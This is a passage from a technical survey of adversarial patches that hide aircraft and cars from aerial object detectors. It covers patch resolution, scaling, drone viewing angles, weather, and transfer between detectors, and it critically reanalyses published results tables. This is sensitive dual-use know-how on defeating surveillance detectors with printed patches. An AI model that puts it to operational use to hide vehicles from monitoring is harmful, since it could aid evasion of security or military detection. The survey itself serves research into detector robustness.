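Adding pixels to a patch should help the attacker little if the image is too coarse to show the extra detail. Lian and colleagues tested this on aircraft by computing two on-object patches against each of ten detectors, one measuring 50 by 50 pixels and the other 150 by 150. The software scales each patch to the aircraft it is placed on, so the finer patch is no larger in the image. The table gives each detector's AP on images with the patches computed against it, and with random pixels for comparison. Lower AP means a stronger attack.

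| Detector | 50-pixel patch | 150-pixel patch | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 6.3% | 18.7% | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 59.2% | 59.2% | 95.1% |
| YOLOv5n | 83.9% | 77.5% | 94.9% |
| YOLOv5s | 63.6% | 69.3% | 95.2% |
| YOLOv5m | 73.5% | 71.4% | 96.4% |
| YOLOv5l | 72.1% | 72.1% | 96.7% |
| YOLOv5x | 73.9% | 77.6% | 96.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 32.9% | 26.2% | 81.4% |
| SSD | 25.1% | 13.5% | 75.7% |
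| Swin-based detector | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.1% |

The coarse and fine patches were each stronger against four of the ten detectors, and they tied on the other two. On average, the coarse patch left 56.4 per cent and the fine one 57.2 per cent.

Some individual gaps are large, at 12 or 13 points for YOLOv2, SSD and the Swin-based detector. A 150-pixel patch can reproduce any 50-pixel pattern exactly, by using a three-by-three block for each original pixel. Where the coarse patch did better, the optimisation of the fine patch must therefore have missed a pattern at least as good, perhaps because it had nine times as many pixels to choose. Against the Swin-based detector, the fine patch did hardly better than random pixels. The fine patch did better in four cases, which could be due to useful detail or a luckier search, and one patch per setting is too few to tell which.

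### Computing one patch for many sizes

An airliner and a small jet differ greatly in size within one picture, and either can appear large or small depending on the camera. This makes it particularly difficult to hide aircraft from YOLOv3, which makes predictions on three grids. The coarse grid mainly detects large objects, and the fine grid mainly detects small ones. As a plane appears larger in the picture, a different grid detects it, and a patch that lowers the score on one grid may have much less effect on another.

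Lu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, tie the size of the patch to the size of the plane. They start with a pattern of 30 by 30 pixels. For a plane whose box is *w* pixels wide and *h* pixels high, the software stretches or shrinks the pattern to

α · *w* / 4 by α · *h* / 4 pixels,

where α is an adjustable factor. With α at 1, a plane in a box of 80 by 60 pixels gets a patch of 20 by 15, and one in a box of 200 by 160 gets 50 by 40. All of these copies share the same 30-by-30 pattern, so each optimisation step has to suit planes of many sizes at once.

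Their loss also differs from the highest-score and average-score versions. They delete the planes from the list of true objects and then reduce YOLOv3's own confidence loss, so that any confidence in a plane counts as an error. They computed each patch on a third of the pictures containing planes and tested it on the rest:

| Image set | AP without a patch | AP with their patch | Points lost | Points lost with the older patch, scaled the same way |
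|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | 93.1% | 44.9% | 48.2 | 27.7 |
| NWPU VHR-10 | 88.1% | 64.2% | 23.9 | 15.4 |
| RSOD | 92.0% | 71.8% | 20.2 | 13.7 |

NWPU VHR-10 is a set of 800 high-resolution overhead images with ten kinds of object. The older patch in the last column comes from the method of Thys and colleagues.

Lu and colleagues did not report a random-pattern control. Their patch may cover 6 per cent of the box, and in Adhikari and colleagues' experiment, random pixels on 4 per cent of the box lowered the detector's score by 48 points. The older patch can partly serve as a control because it covered the planes to the same extent. Unless its pattern helped the detector, covering accounts for at most 27.7 of the points lost on DOTA, and the new pattern accounts for at least 20.5. By the same reasoning, the new pattern's minimum contribution on RSOD is only 6.5 points.

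The comparison is less useful for judging the scaling because both patches used it. The gain must come from the rest of the method, chiefly the loss. Lu and colleagues did not include a patch of one fixed pixel size on the same planes, which would have shown how much the scaling contributed.

Lu and colleagues also tried five sizes for the stored pattern. Performance improved up to 30 by 30 pixels and then fell slightly at 40 and 50. The software rescales every version to the same fraction of the plane, so the test varies the number of pixels in the pattern rather than the size of the patch on the plane. Lu and colleagues discuss the result as an effect of patch size and find it odd that a bigger patch should do worse. They suggest that the larger patterns picked up noise-like pixels during the optimisation. If the result is interpreted as an effect of pixel count, it agrees with the results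 of Lian and colleagues.

Scaling the patch with the object accurately models altitude, because a sheet on a plane shrinks in proportion to the plane as the camera climbs. When applied to different types of aircraft, this scaling assumes that the attacker prints a larger sheet for a larger plane. An airliner 40 metres long with a 36-metre wingspan would need a sheet of 10 by 9 metres, while a jet of 15 by 10 metres would need one of about 3.8 by 2.5 metres.

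The Vanishing-Truth Patch of Li and colleagues is a newer attempt to make a single pattern work over a continuous range of sizes. They optimise the patch with a purpose-built loss and a step called geometry-aware adaptive scaling, which adjusts the patch to the object. They tested it against YOLOv3 and two sizes of YOLOv5 on MAR20, a set of images showing military aircraft at many scales. They report a high success rate on all three detectors and better results than the methods they compared it with. All three detectors are anchor-based, meaning they start from reference boxes of preset sizes. The experiments do not cover detectors without such boxes, which assign objects to their grids differently.

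A digital attack avoids much of the difficulty with distance. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, laid a faint pattern over whole video frames, changing no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255. They computed it on infrared footage of vehicles 1,500 metres away, with some random zooming. At the other distances, which ranged from 1,000 to 4,500 metres, it cut YOLOv3's median mAP by more than 95 per cent. The vehicles' apparent width varies more than fourfold over that range, but the pattern stays the same size because the software adds it after the camera has recorded the frame. One pattern can therefore suppress detection of vehicles of very different apparent sizes, whereas the detail in a printed patch shrinks with distance along with the vehicle.

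### Oblique views from drones

Satellite pictures mostly look down steeply, while a drone often looks ahead at an angle. Tilting the camera by an angle θ from the vertical affects a flat sheet in two ways. At the same height, the distance to the sheet grows from *H* to *H* / cos θ, so everything on it looks smaller. The sheet also appears foreshortened along the line of sight. If it spans *n* pixels from directly above, it spans about

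*n* · cos θ pixels across and *n* · cos² θ pixels in depth.

The 1.2-metre patch is 13 pixels wide once the software has shrunk the frame to 640 pixels. At a tilt of 45 degrees it measures about 9 by 6.5 pixels, and at 60 degrees about 6.5 by 3, a loss of seven-eighths of its area in the image. The tilt also brings the doors and windows into view, so the detector can use more of the car's features, and the roof makes up less of the visible car.

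A car can also hide strips on the ground from the camera. If the camera views the car at an angle θ from vertical, a car 1.5 metres high hides the ground behind it to a distance of about 1.5 · tan θ metres. A camera 40 metres up a building, looking at a car 20 metres out from it, cannot see the first 75 centimetres of ground on the car's far side, where a 20-centimetre strip would probably lie. Software that pastes strips around a car in an edited image leaves them all in full view. This may partly explain why the strips around cars on the side street did worse when printed, although Du and colleagues do not report the viewing angle.

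Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, computed patches specifically for drone views. They argue that earlier aerial work relied on satellite-style pictures, which lack a drone's changes of angle, distance and brightness. They used VisDrone and attacked a small and a large version of YOLOv5. The patch covered 30 per cent of each object's box. The mAP figures below are for the small version, which had first learned from everyday photographs:

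| | No patch | Random pixels | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Buses | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Trucks | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The pattern matters more for cars than for buses and trucks. Random pixels accounted for 17 of the 60 points lost on cars, and the computed pattern accounted for the other 43. On buses and trucks, random pixels alone had about seven-tenths of the computed patch's effect.

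When the patch grew from 20 to 30 per cent of the car's bounding box, the share of previously detected cars that it hid rose from 41 to 78 per cent. Van Etten tested 24 patches on VisDrone images and found a correlation of 0.83 between patch size and the drop in vehicle detection, though the patches also differed in opacity and other settings. However, covering 30 per cent of the box requires a large patch. Seen from directly above, a car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 metres has a box of 8.1 square metres, so the patch would have to cover 2.4 square metres, more than twice the area of Du and colleagues' roof sheet.

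The test is easier than real drone footage because Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas removed every object smaller than 0.05 per cent of the image, to leave a reasonable area for the patch. At the detector's input size of 640 by 640 pixels, that cut-off is about 14 by 14 pixels. It excludes distant vehicles, which have the least room for a patch. VisDrone's bounding boxes are mostly small already, and shrinking the images to fit the detector makes them smaller.

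The pictures are taken at an oblique angle, but the software adds each patch as if it were a square board facing the camera. It scales the patch to the car's bounding box and rotates it by up to 20 degrees within the image plane, without foreshortening it. No sheet fixed to a roof could look like that from every direction. The experiment shows that a flat pattern can hide cars whose sides are visible, but a roof patch seen from the same angle would be narrower and sit higher in the box. Lu and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that future work apply perspective transformation to the patch.

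### The heights tested outdoors

The outdoor trials cover a narrow range of heights. Du and colleagues tested at 40 and 60 metres, and Hartnett and colleagues mostly at about 120 metres. Neither group tested a working patch at a series of heights while keeping the car, camera and pattern the same. A drone could measure how the patch's effect changes with height in a single morning by climbing slowly over one parked car, first with the patch and then without.

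None of the studies with printed patches used real satellite images, although Du and colleagues present their results as evidence of a threat to satellite image analysis. The comparison has some basis if their software shrank the frames to 256 pixels, because the resulting 23 centimetres per pixel is close to the resolution of a sharp satellite image. But each pixel in a shrunken frame is the average of 225 pixels from a camera 60 metres away, which removes most of the noise. A satellite records each pixel directly, from hundreds of kilometres up and through the whole atmosphere.

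Aircraft would suit a first satellite test better than cars because patches on them can span more pixels. At 0.30 metres per pixel, Du and colleagues' car-roof sheet would span about 4 pixels by 3. On a 40-metre airliner, the small patch that Adhikari and colleagues tried in edited images would span 13 pixels by 12, and their large one 27 by 24.

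## Light, shadow, weather and motion

Even when a patch spans enough pixels, its colours in the image may differ from the printed ones. Sun, shade, haze, rain and dust change the light reaching the camera from the patch, and movement blurs the image. The outdoor trials measured performance in sun, in shade and on moving cars. The evidence for rain, fog and snow comes from photographs with weather effects added by software.

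### What the camera records

A simple model gives the brightness that a pixel records in one colour channel:

*I* = *T* · (*E* · *ρ* + *S*) + *A* · (1 − *T*).

Here *ρ* is the share of light the printed colour reflects, *E* is the light falling on the sheet, and *S* is the shine from its surface. *T* is the share of light that crosses the air without scattering, and *A* is the brightness of the haze. The optimisation adjusts only *ρ*.

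Shade lowers *E*, so all the printed colours darken by the same factor. This preserves their ratios but shrinks the differences between them. The colours also turn slightly blue, because most of the light in shade comes from the sky. The camera can compensate with a longer exposure, but it may not if the rest of the street is in the sun. A shadow that covers only half the patch also adds a sharp edge to the pattern. Random brightness changes applied to the whole patch during training do not make it robust to that edge.

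Glare raises *S*. The reflected light has the colour of the sun rather than of the ink, so it washes out the pattern, and strong glare turns the pixels white. A flat sheet on a roof behaves like a poor mirror, so a camera 27 degrees from the vertical catches the most glare when the sun is 27 degrees from the vertical on the opposite side. In the Mojave trial, Hartnett and colleagues found that glare, dust and foliage distorted the patch's recorded pixels and also made the Jeep itself harder to detect, but they did not measure the effect of light separately.

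Haze, fog and dust lower *T* and lay a pale veil over the picture. If visibility *V* is the distance at which 2 per cent of the contrast remains, then *T* = 0.02^(*d*/*V*) for a camera at distance *d*. The table gives the share of the difference between two printed colours that reaches a camera pointing straight down:

| Visibility | From 40 m | From 60 m | From 120 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km (light haze) | 98% | 98% | 95% |
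| 1 km (thin fog) | 86% | 79% | 63% |
| 200 m (thick fog) | 46% | 31% | 10% |

Light haze should have little effect on images from a low-flying drone, but it affects satellite images more. Fog fades the car as well as the patch, so it weakens both the detector and the attack.

Rain acts partly like thin fog, but it also leaves streaks in the picture and drops on the lens. Water on a printed patch darkens the paper and makes it shinier.

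Motion blur depends on how far the car moves while the shutter is open. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car travels 17 centimetres in a fiftieth of a second and less than 1 centimetre in a thousandth. The longer exposure would smear the pattern over 11 pixels at 1.5 centimetres per pixel. If software then shrinks the frame to 23 centimetres per pixel, the smear is narrower than one pixel and hardly matters. Blur should be worst at dusk, when cameras need longer exposures.

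### Sun and shade on the side street

Du and colleagues filmed two cars with roof patches in both sun and shade. The table gives the OSR, where lower means a stronger attack:

| Car | Parked in the sun | Parked in the shade | Moving, in sun and shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 |
| White | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 |

Light made no difference to the patch's effect on the parked grey car. On the white car, the patch worked better in the shade, where it cut the score by 80 per cent, compared with 72 per cent in the sun. If each car scored 0.90 without a patch, its average score with one would be 0.26 or lower in all four parked tests, far below the detection threshold of 0.5.

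Shade itself may explain part of the white car's result. The paper does not break down the 526 unpatched street frames by lighting. If most of them show the white car in the sun, and the detector gives it a lower score in the shade even without a patch, the OSR includes that difference in the patch's measured effect. Shade would have to lower the unpatched score by 31 per cent to explain the whole gap. The grey car shows no sign of such an effect, but a white car may lose more contrast with the road in shadow.

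In the car park, the blue car stood in the shade and had an OSR of 0.208, while the grey and white cars stood in the sun and had OSRs of 0.509 and 0.746. No car was filmed there in both sun and shade, so the effect of light cannot be separated from differences between the cars. The two sunlit cars differed by 0.237, while the largest difference between sun and shade for a single car on the side street was 0.088, so something about the cars or their parking spaces mattered more than light did on the street. The blue car also had a visibly lower score before it carried a patch, which made it easier to hide.

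A car's own shadow can fall on strips laid on the ground beside it, a problem that roof patches avoid. At the latitude of Adelaide, where Du and colleagues work, a car 1.5 metres high casts a shadow about 2.4 metres long at noon in midwinter and 30 centimetres long in midsummer. Either is long enough to cover a 20-centimetre strip beside the car. Software that pastes the strips into a photograph lays them over the shadow at full brightness. The researchers filmed the printed strips only around parked cars in the sun, where the cars' shadows would fall on them, so shadow may be another reason the strips did worse outdoors than in edited images.

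### Moving cars

The patch on the grey car was weaker when the car moved. Its OSR rose to 0.343, which would still reduce a score of 0.90 to 0.31 on average. The moving footage mixes sun and shade, but that can't explain the rise, because the parked car's OSR was about 0.25 in both. If the white car was in the sun nearly all the time, its OSR of 0.286 could mean that motion didn't weaken the patch. If it was in the shade half the time, the expected OSR based on the parked results would be about 0.24, so motion may have weakened the patch.

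Blur is only one possible cause of the grey car's result. A moving car also changes its angle to the camera and its position in the frame, and it crosses the edges of shadows. The published averages do not separate these effects. They also do not show how often the car's score briefly rose above the threshold, which matters if the operator's software needs only occasional detections to track a car from frame to frame.

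In *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate the blur caused by distance while optimising a patch. They report that the patch remains effective under changes of light, motion and angle. Their work concerns object detection in general, so it does not show how well a roof patch works when seen from a drone.

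### How software makes weather

Du and colleagues added weather with Automold, a software library written for road scenes. Woo and Lee use the same kinds of effect and give the full recipe. For each picture, their software picks one of seven treatments with equal probability:

- Brightening multiplies the lightness by a random factor between 1 and 2.
- Darkening multiplies it by a random factor between 0 and 1.
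- Snow multiplies the lightness of all pixels below a random threshold by 2.5.
- Rain draws slanted grey streaks 20 pixels long, blurs the picture and darkens it by 30 per cent.
- Fog overlays semi-transparent white circles and blurs the result.
- Autumn recolours small blocks of the picture in one of four autumnal hues.
- The last treatment leaves the picture unchanged.

The software pastes in the patch before applying the weather to the whole picture, so the car, the ground and the patch all change together. This order is sensible because real fog would also affect all three.

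The effects are crude. One in ten darkened pictures keeps less than a tenth of its original lightness, which leaves little detail for a detector to use or a patch to disrupt. The snow effect can make dark pixels brighter than lighter ones. With a threshold of 90 on the scale from 0 to 255, a pixel at 80 becomes 200 while one at 100 stays at 100. Real snow would settle on the roof and bury the patch. The rain looks like rain seen through a car's windscreen, but a camera pointing straight down looks along the path of the drops and would record dots or short streaks. If the picture is several thousand pixels wide, shrinking it for the detector would remove most of the streaks and blur, leaving mainly the darkening.

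A patch that does well in these tests has therefore withstood large changes in brightness, colour and contrast, but that falls well short of showing that it would work in wet weather.

### Training a patch with weather

Weather augmentation ought to produce a patch that gives up some strength in clear pictures and gains some in bad weather. Du and colleagues found that it lost strength in both. The table gives the AORR for roof patches in edited images, where higher means a stronger attack:

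| Scene | Test pictures | Trained without weather | Trained with weather | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | clear | 71.2% | 60.2% | 29.0% |
| Side street | synthetic weather | 61.5% | 55.8% | 30.3% |
| Car park | clear | 87.8% | 85.6% | 51.3% |
| Car park | synthetic weather | 76.8% | 69.3% | 29.4% |

The results in synthetic weather are surprising because the pattern optimised with weather scored lower there than the one optimised without it, even though the optimisation with weather could have produced the same pattern. Either the search missed a better pattern, or lowering the highest objectness score in each picture is not equivalent to raising the AORR.

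Woo and Lee favour a version of the first explanation. Fog, rain and large brightness changes alter edges and colours across the whole picture, so the corrections from one training picture may contradict those from the next. Haze and blur can also mask the patch, leaving the optimisation little to correct. Du and colleagues observed that their weather-trained patches were dimmer, so the weather did at least influence the patterns. Neither paper reports whether a longer search would have closed the gap.

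The size of the loss is uncertain. Du and colleagues tested on 63 pictures of the street and 65 of the car park, and with seven equally likely treatments, each treatment had only about nine pictures per site. When they added weather, the figure for the random patch fell from 51 to 29 per cent in the car park but hardly changed on the street. This suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

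Woo and Lee repeated the experiment on the side street with all three of their layouts and reported both mAP and AORR. A stronger attack produces a lower mAP and a higher AORR.

| Layout | Test pictures | mAP, trained without weather | mAP, trained with weather | AORR, trained without weather | AORR, trained with weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | clear | 5.98% | 4.10% | 72.6% | 53.8% |
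| Surrounding | clear | 7.46% | 4.93% | 85.5% | 79.4% |
| Two-sided | clear | 10.85% | 5.54% | 67.4% | 66.5% |
| Roof | synthetic weather | 7.07% | 6.38% | 64.1% | 54.4% |
| Surrounding | synthetic weather | 9.52% | 6.57% | 78.0% | 71.8% |
| Two-sided | synthetic weather | 13.50% | 12.28% | 62.4% | 59.4% |

The weather-trained patch is weaker in all six rows when measured by AORR but stronger in all six when measured by mAP. Woo and Lee conclude from the AORR that weather augmentation is unnecessary and may even weaken the attack, but they do not discuss the opposite mAP results.

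Their conclusion that weather training does not make detection worse is too broad. The table supports the claim that it makes objectness scores fall less on average, but detection was worse with it every time. As with the placement of patches, an average fall in objectness does not show how many cars score below the threshold. An attacker trying to hide cars needs that number, and neither paper gives it for these edited images. Counting the cars that still score above 0.5 with each patch would need no new photographs.

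The mAP result is also uncertain. The six rows come from only three pairs of patches, each tested twice, and all three pairs would differ in the same direction by chance one time in four. Most of the gaps are under 3 points. In Du and colleagues' tests, patches trained without weather did better on both average precision and AORR. The two nearly identical experiments therefore agree about objectness but disagree about precision. The detectors may explain the disagreement, since each team trained its own YOLOv3, but testing this would require repeated runs.

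Because of the AORR result, Du and colleagues printed only patches trained without weather for the outdoor trial, and they did not compute a weather-trained version of the strips. They therefore dropped weather training based on tests with edited images. In those tests, the strips had also outperformed the roof patch, but the outdoor trial reversed that order.

### What bad weather does without a patch

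Synthetic weather alone cut the mAP of Woo and Lee's detector from 56 to 34 per cent, and adding the ordinary roof patch cut it to 7 per cent. Someone who compared only the clear, unpatched images with the patched images in synthetic weather would attribute the whole 49-point drop to the patch, although the weather caused 22 points of it.

In clear pictures, mAP was 70 to 73 per cent lower with patches trained without weather effects than with their random-pattern controls. In synthetic weather, it was 57 per cent lower with patches on the roof, 47 per cent lower with patches around the car and 53 per cent lower with patches on its two sides. The detector finds fewer cars in bad weather, but less of the loss is due to the computed pattern.

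Woo and Lee's test of the smoothness penalty gives a hint about which patterns suffer most. All of these strips were trained with weather:

| TV weight γ | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AORR in clear pictures | 33% | 81% | 79% | 54% | 47% |
| AORR in synthetic weather | 37% | 71% | 72% | 56% | 53% |

The strongest strips lost 8 to 9 points in bad weather, while the nearly single-coloured strips gained 6. This may be because haze and blur remove detail but preserve broad areas of colour, although the unsmoothed strips, which are full of fine detail, also gained a few points. Weak patches of any kind may hold up because they have less effect to lose.

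An outdoor trial in bad weather has to compare the patched car with an unpatched car in the same rain or fog, not with footage from a clear day.

### Physical models of light

A renderer, software that computes how light falls on a three-dimensional scene, can replace the crude overlays. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes*, built six such scenes to test the method that matches a patch's colours to its surroundings. They render a scene under chosen lighting, compute a patch using the resulting pictures, place the patch in the scene and render it again. The patch is then lit like everything else in the scene, and the pictures with and without it are otherwise identical, which no outdoor trial can achieve. The result still depends on how accurately the renderer reproduces paper,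 sky and camera.

Other researchers use renderers to design camouflage for an entire vehicle. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tests such camouflage on synthetic overhead images. *Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025) attacks drone detectors and simulates indirect light, surface reflectance and scattering in the air during training. It reports a success rate of 84.5 per cent over time, in digital and physical tests that also varied the distance. This single rate does not isolate the effect of the light model, and a full coat of paint gives the attacker far more area than a sheet on the roof. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to clothing that hides people from drones, and estimates the lighting from the background.

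The clearest evidence that training camouflage in varied weather can help comes from street-level pictures. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) covers a simulated car in a computed pattern and varies the height of the sun and the density of the fog, with four settings of each. Six detectors averaged an AP of 23 per cent against camouflage trained in one kind of weather and 17 per cent against camouflage trained in several. An enhanced training set with still more kinds of weather lowered the average to 8 per cent, but that set also had more camera positions and a different paint, so the further drop can't be attributed to weather alone.

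The same camouflage also worked in simulated weather absent from its training, including rain. On printed 1:12 models photographed in sunlight, shadow and dim light, it lowered average AP from 92 to 45 per cent, a much smaller drop than in the simulator. The tests in fog and rain were all simulated.

Several differences could explain why weather training helped there but lowered the AORR for roof patches. The renderer changes the light consistently, whereas the overlays jump from near darkness to artificial snow. The pattern also covers the whole car, and the training set had more than 30,000 pictures, compared with 780 for the side street. The failure in aerial images may therefore be due more to the overlays and the small training set than to weather training in general.

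*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues against training camouflage for its average performance across conditions. Suppose one pattern leaves a car's detection score at 0.05 in nine kinds of light and 0.95 in the tenth, while another leaves it at 0.30 in all ten. The first has the lower average, 0.14 against 0.30, but it fails in one kind of light, while the second always keeps the score below 0.5. The paper's method searches for the camera positions and lighting in which the camouflage does worst and trains on those. It was designed for driving scenes, but the argument applies at least as well to a patch seen from a drone, since the attacker doesn't choose when the drone arrives.

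None of the aerial patch trials described so far measured a printed patch in real rain, fog or snow, at dusk, or in different seasons at the same place. None measured the effect of a tree's or building's shadow moving across the patch, and Woo and Lee list moving shadows and partly covered patches among the limits of their analysis. The lack of tests in heavy weather matters less, because thick cloud blocks an ordinary satellite camera and heavy rain keeps many small drones on the ground. Low sun and moving shadows occur on good flying days, so a patch would be exposed to them far more often than to storms.

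## Whether a patch works on detectors it was not made for

A patch with the right size, colours and position can still fail if the drone's software runs a different detector from the one used to make the patch. Even if the attacker guesses the detector correctly, the operator can later replace it with a software update. In edited images of aircraft, patches do transfer to other detectors, but their effect depends more on the target detector than on the one used to make them.

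### Why a patch might transfer

Detectors trained on the same pictures learn from the same planes, shadows and aprons, so they are likely to share some weaknesses. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, cite an experiment by Staff and colleagues in which attacks transferred better the more training data two detectors had in common. Detectors trained on different aerial pictures can also share features, because many are first trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Woo and Lee's YOLOv3, for example, was trained on COCO before it was trained to find cars from above.

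A detector's design probably also affects whether a patch works on it. YOLOv5 comes in five sizes (n, s, m, l and x, from smallest to largest), which share a basic layout but differ in the number and width of their layers. Lian and colleagues noticed that patches for the four larger sizes look alike, while patches for YOLO detectors and for Faster R-CNN have completely different styles. Bayer and colleagues checked this more systematically by mapping 280 patches according to the features an image classifier extracted from them. Patches made for the same family of detectors tended to be close together on the map.

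Covering part of the plane can also lower the score on every detector, so each target detector needs its own random-pattern control.

### Ten detectors and ten patches on the plane

The 2022 benchmark by Lian and colleagues includes that control for patches placed on the aircraft. They trained ten detectors on DOTA, computed one patch against each, and tested every patch on all ten. The table shows the AP that remained, in per cent, with source detectors in rows and target detectors in columns. AP without a patch is 100% by definition. Bold figures are for patches tested on the detector they were computed against, and FR stands for Faster R-CNN.

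| Patch computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | v5n | v5s | v5m | v5l | v5x | FR | SSD | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | **6** | 66 | 80 | 73 | 81 | 79 | 78 | 69 | 48 | 86 |
| YOLOv3 | 19 | **59** | 75 | 66 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 35 | 29 | 83 |
| YOLOv5n | 64 | 89 | **84** | 85 | 92 | 89 | 92 | 37 | 40 | 81 |
| YOLOv5s | 9 | 65 | 78 | **64** | 75 | 74 | 76 | 54 | 38 | 84 |
| YOLOv5m | 13 | 67 | 78 | 67 | **74** | 75 | 78 | 54 | 42 | 84 |
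| YOLOv5l | 12 | 66 | 78 | 67 | 74 | **72** | 75 | 56 | 41 | 84 |
| YOLOv5x | 9 | 66 | 78 | 66 | 75 | 75 | **74** | 55 | 40 | 84 |
| Faster R-CNN | 14 | 77 | 85 | 81 | 85 | 84 | 85 | **33** | 34 | 80 |
| SSD | 28 | 73 | 82 | 78 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 31 | **25** | 79 |
| Swin-based | 66 | 81 | 85 | 84 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 30 | 34 | **74** |
| Random pixels | 94 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 81 | 76 | 89 |

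A pattern's contribution is the figure for random pixels minus the pattern's figure in the same column. The patch made for SSD lowers SSD's figure by 75 points, to 25 per cent. Random pixels alone lower it by 24 points, so the pattern accounts for about 51. The correction is smaller for the YOLO detectors, which lose only 3 to 6 points to random pixels.

The next table does this subtraction for every target. The second row averages the nine patches computed on other detectors.

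| Points lost beyond the control | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | v5n | v5s | v5m | v5l | v5x | FR | SSD | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own patch | 88 | 36 | 11 | 32 | 23 | 25 | 23 | 49 | 51 | 15 |
| Other detectors' patches | 68 | 23 | 15 | 21 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 35 | 37 | 6 |

On average across the ten target detectors, a patch made for the detector lowers its score by 35 points, and a patch made for another detector lowers it by 25. Transferred patches therefore keep about 70 per cent of the effect. However, most of these detectors lose fairly little even to patches made for them, which limits how useful the patches are to an attacker.

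The patch made for YOLOv2 cuts that detector's score from 94.2 per cent with the control to 6.3 per cent, but cuts YOLOv5x's only from 96.6 to 78.4 per cent. A patch made for YOLOv5x with full access to it still leaves it at 73.9 per cent, only 4.5 points lower. About 65 points of the 70-point gap between the YOLOv2 patch's effects on the two detectors therefore arise because YOLOv5x is harder to fool, and the rest from poor transfer.

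### Two headline figures from one weak detector

The benchmark's abstract reports drops in average precision of up to 87.86 per cent with full access to the detector and 85.48 per cent without it. These are percentage points, measured on YOLOv2 from the control's 94.19 down to 6.33 and 8.71. The second drop is for a patch made for YOLOv5x, so it shows how well a patch made on a newer detector works against an old, fragile one.

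In the same benchmark, a patch computed on YOLOv3 with the older method of Thys and colleagues lowered YOLOv2's score further, to 6.87 per cent, a drop of 87.3 points. The new method's 85.48-point drop therefore reflects YOLOv2's weakness at least as much as the method's strength.

When the new method's patches in the large table above are tested on detectors they were not made for, the largest drop among the other nine targets is 52 points, on Faster R-CNN. Across YOLOv3 and the five sizes of YOLOv5, the largest drop is 30 points. The Swin-based detector loses only 15 points to the patch made for it and at most 10 to any other patch in the table.

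An AP of 78 per cent on YOLOv5x is a poor result for someone trying to hide a plane. An operator would still be likely to see most of the planes, although AP does not measure the share of planes found.

### Relatives and odd results

The table supports the idea that related detectors share weaknesses. On each of the four larger YOLOv5 detectors, patches made for the other three left AP within 5 points of where the detector's own patch left it. Patches made for Faster R-CNN, SSD and the Swin-based detector were less effective, leaving AP 7 to 20 points higher than the detector's own patch did. An attacker who guesses the right detector family but the wrong model size therefore loses little effectiveness.

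The YOLOv3 patch worked about as well on those four YOLOv5 detectors as patches made for other YOLOv5 versions did, although YOLOv3 has a different design. Lian and colleagues trained both YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 with code published by Ultralytics, so the detectors probably have similar training procedures and image preparation. Those similarities may help a patch transfer as much as a similar network design does.

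Some patches work better on a detector than the patch made for it, which is harder to explain. The Swin-based detector's patch lowers Faster R-CNN to 29.6 per cent, while Faster R-CNN's own patch lowers it to 32.9 per cent. SSD's patch also does slightly better than Faster R-CNN's own. The YOLOv5n result is stranger, because seven of the nine other patches work better on it than its own.

The search had full access to the target and could have found any of those stronger patterns, so it must have stopped short of the best one. A small gap can also arise because the search lowers the average objectness score, while the table reports AP. That mismatch may explain the 3-point gap on Faster R-CNN. The YOLOv5n patch looks more like a failed search, as it barely beats random pixels on YOLOv5x.

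Lian and colleagues repeated the whole test with patterns of 150 by 150 pixels instead of 50 by 50, and several of these oddities reversed. The table gives the AP left by a few of the patches:

| Patch and target | 50 by 50 pixels | 150 by 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2's patch on Faster R-CNN | 69% | 15% |
| YOLOv2's patch on SSD | 48% | 11% |
| YOLOv5n's patch on YOLOv2 | 64% | 21% |
| Swin-based patch on Faster R-CNN | 30% | 75% |
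| Swin-based patch on SSD | 34% | 73% |

The finer YOLOv2 patch weakened Faster R-CNN and SSD more than any of the coarse patches did, including the ones made for those two detectors. The finer Swin-based patch had almost no more effect than the control. The paper reports only one patch for each source and resolution, and changing the resolution also changes which patch the search finds. A single cell in the large table can therefore change by 50 points for reasons that have nothing to do with the relationship between the two detectors. Averages over many patches are more reliable, and the Swin patch's success against Faster R-CNN is too little evidence to support a theory.

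Every detector in the benchmark was trained on DOTA. If Staff and colleagues are right, this shared training data makes transfer easier, but a real attacker may not have access to the operator's training images.

### Patches beside the plane

Lian and colleagues made a second set of patches to place beside the plane. The table has the same layout as the previous one. Its last two rows average the results for the nine patches made for other detectors, first for the set beside the plane and then, for comparison, for the set on it.

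| Patch computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | v5n | v5s | v5m | v5l | v5x | FR | SSD | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | **21** | 72 | 51 | 65 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 42 | 48 | 69 |
| YOLOv3 | 55 | **65** | 57 | 67 | 67 | 73 | 68 | 46 | 49 | 58 |
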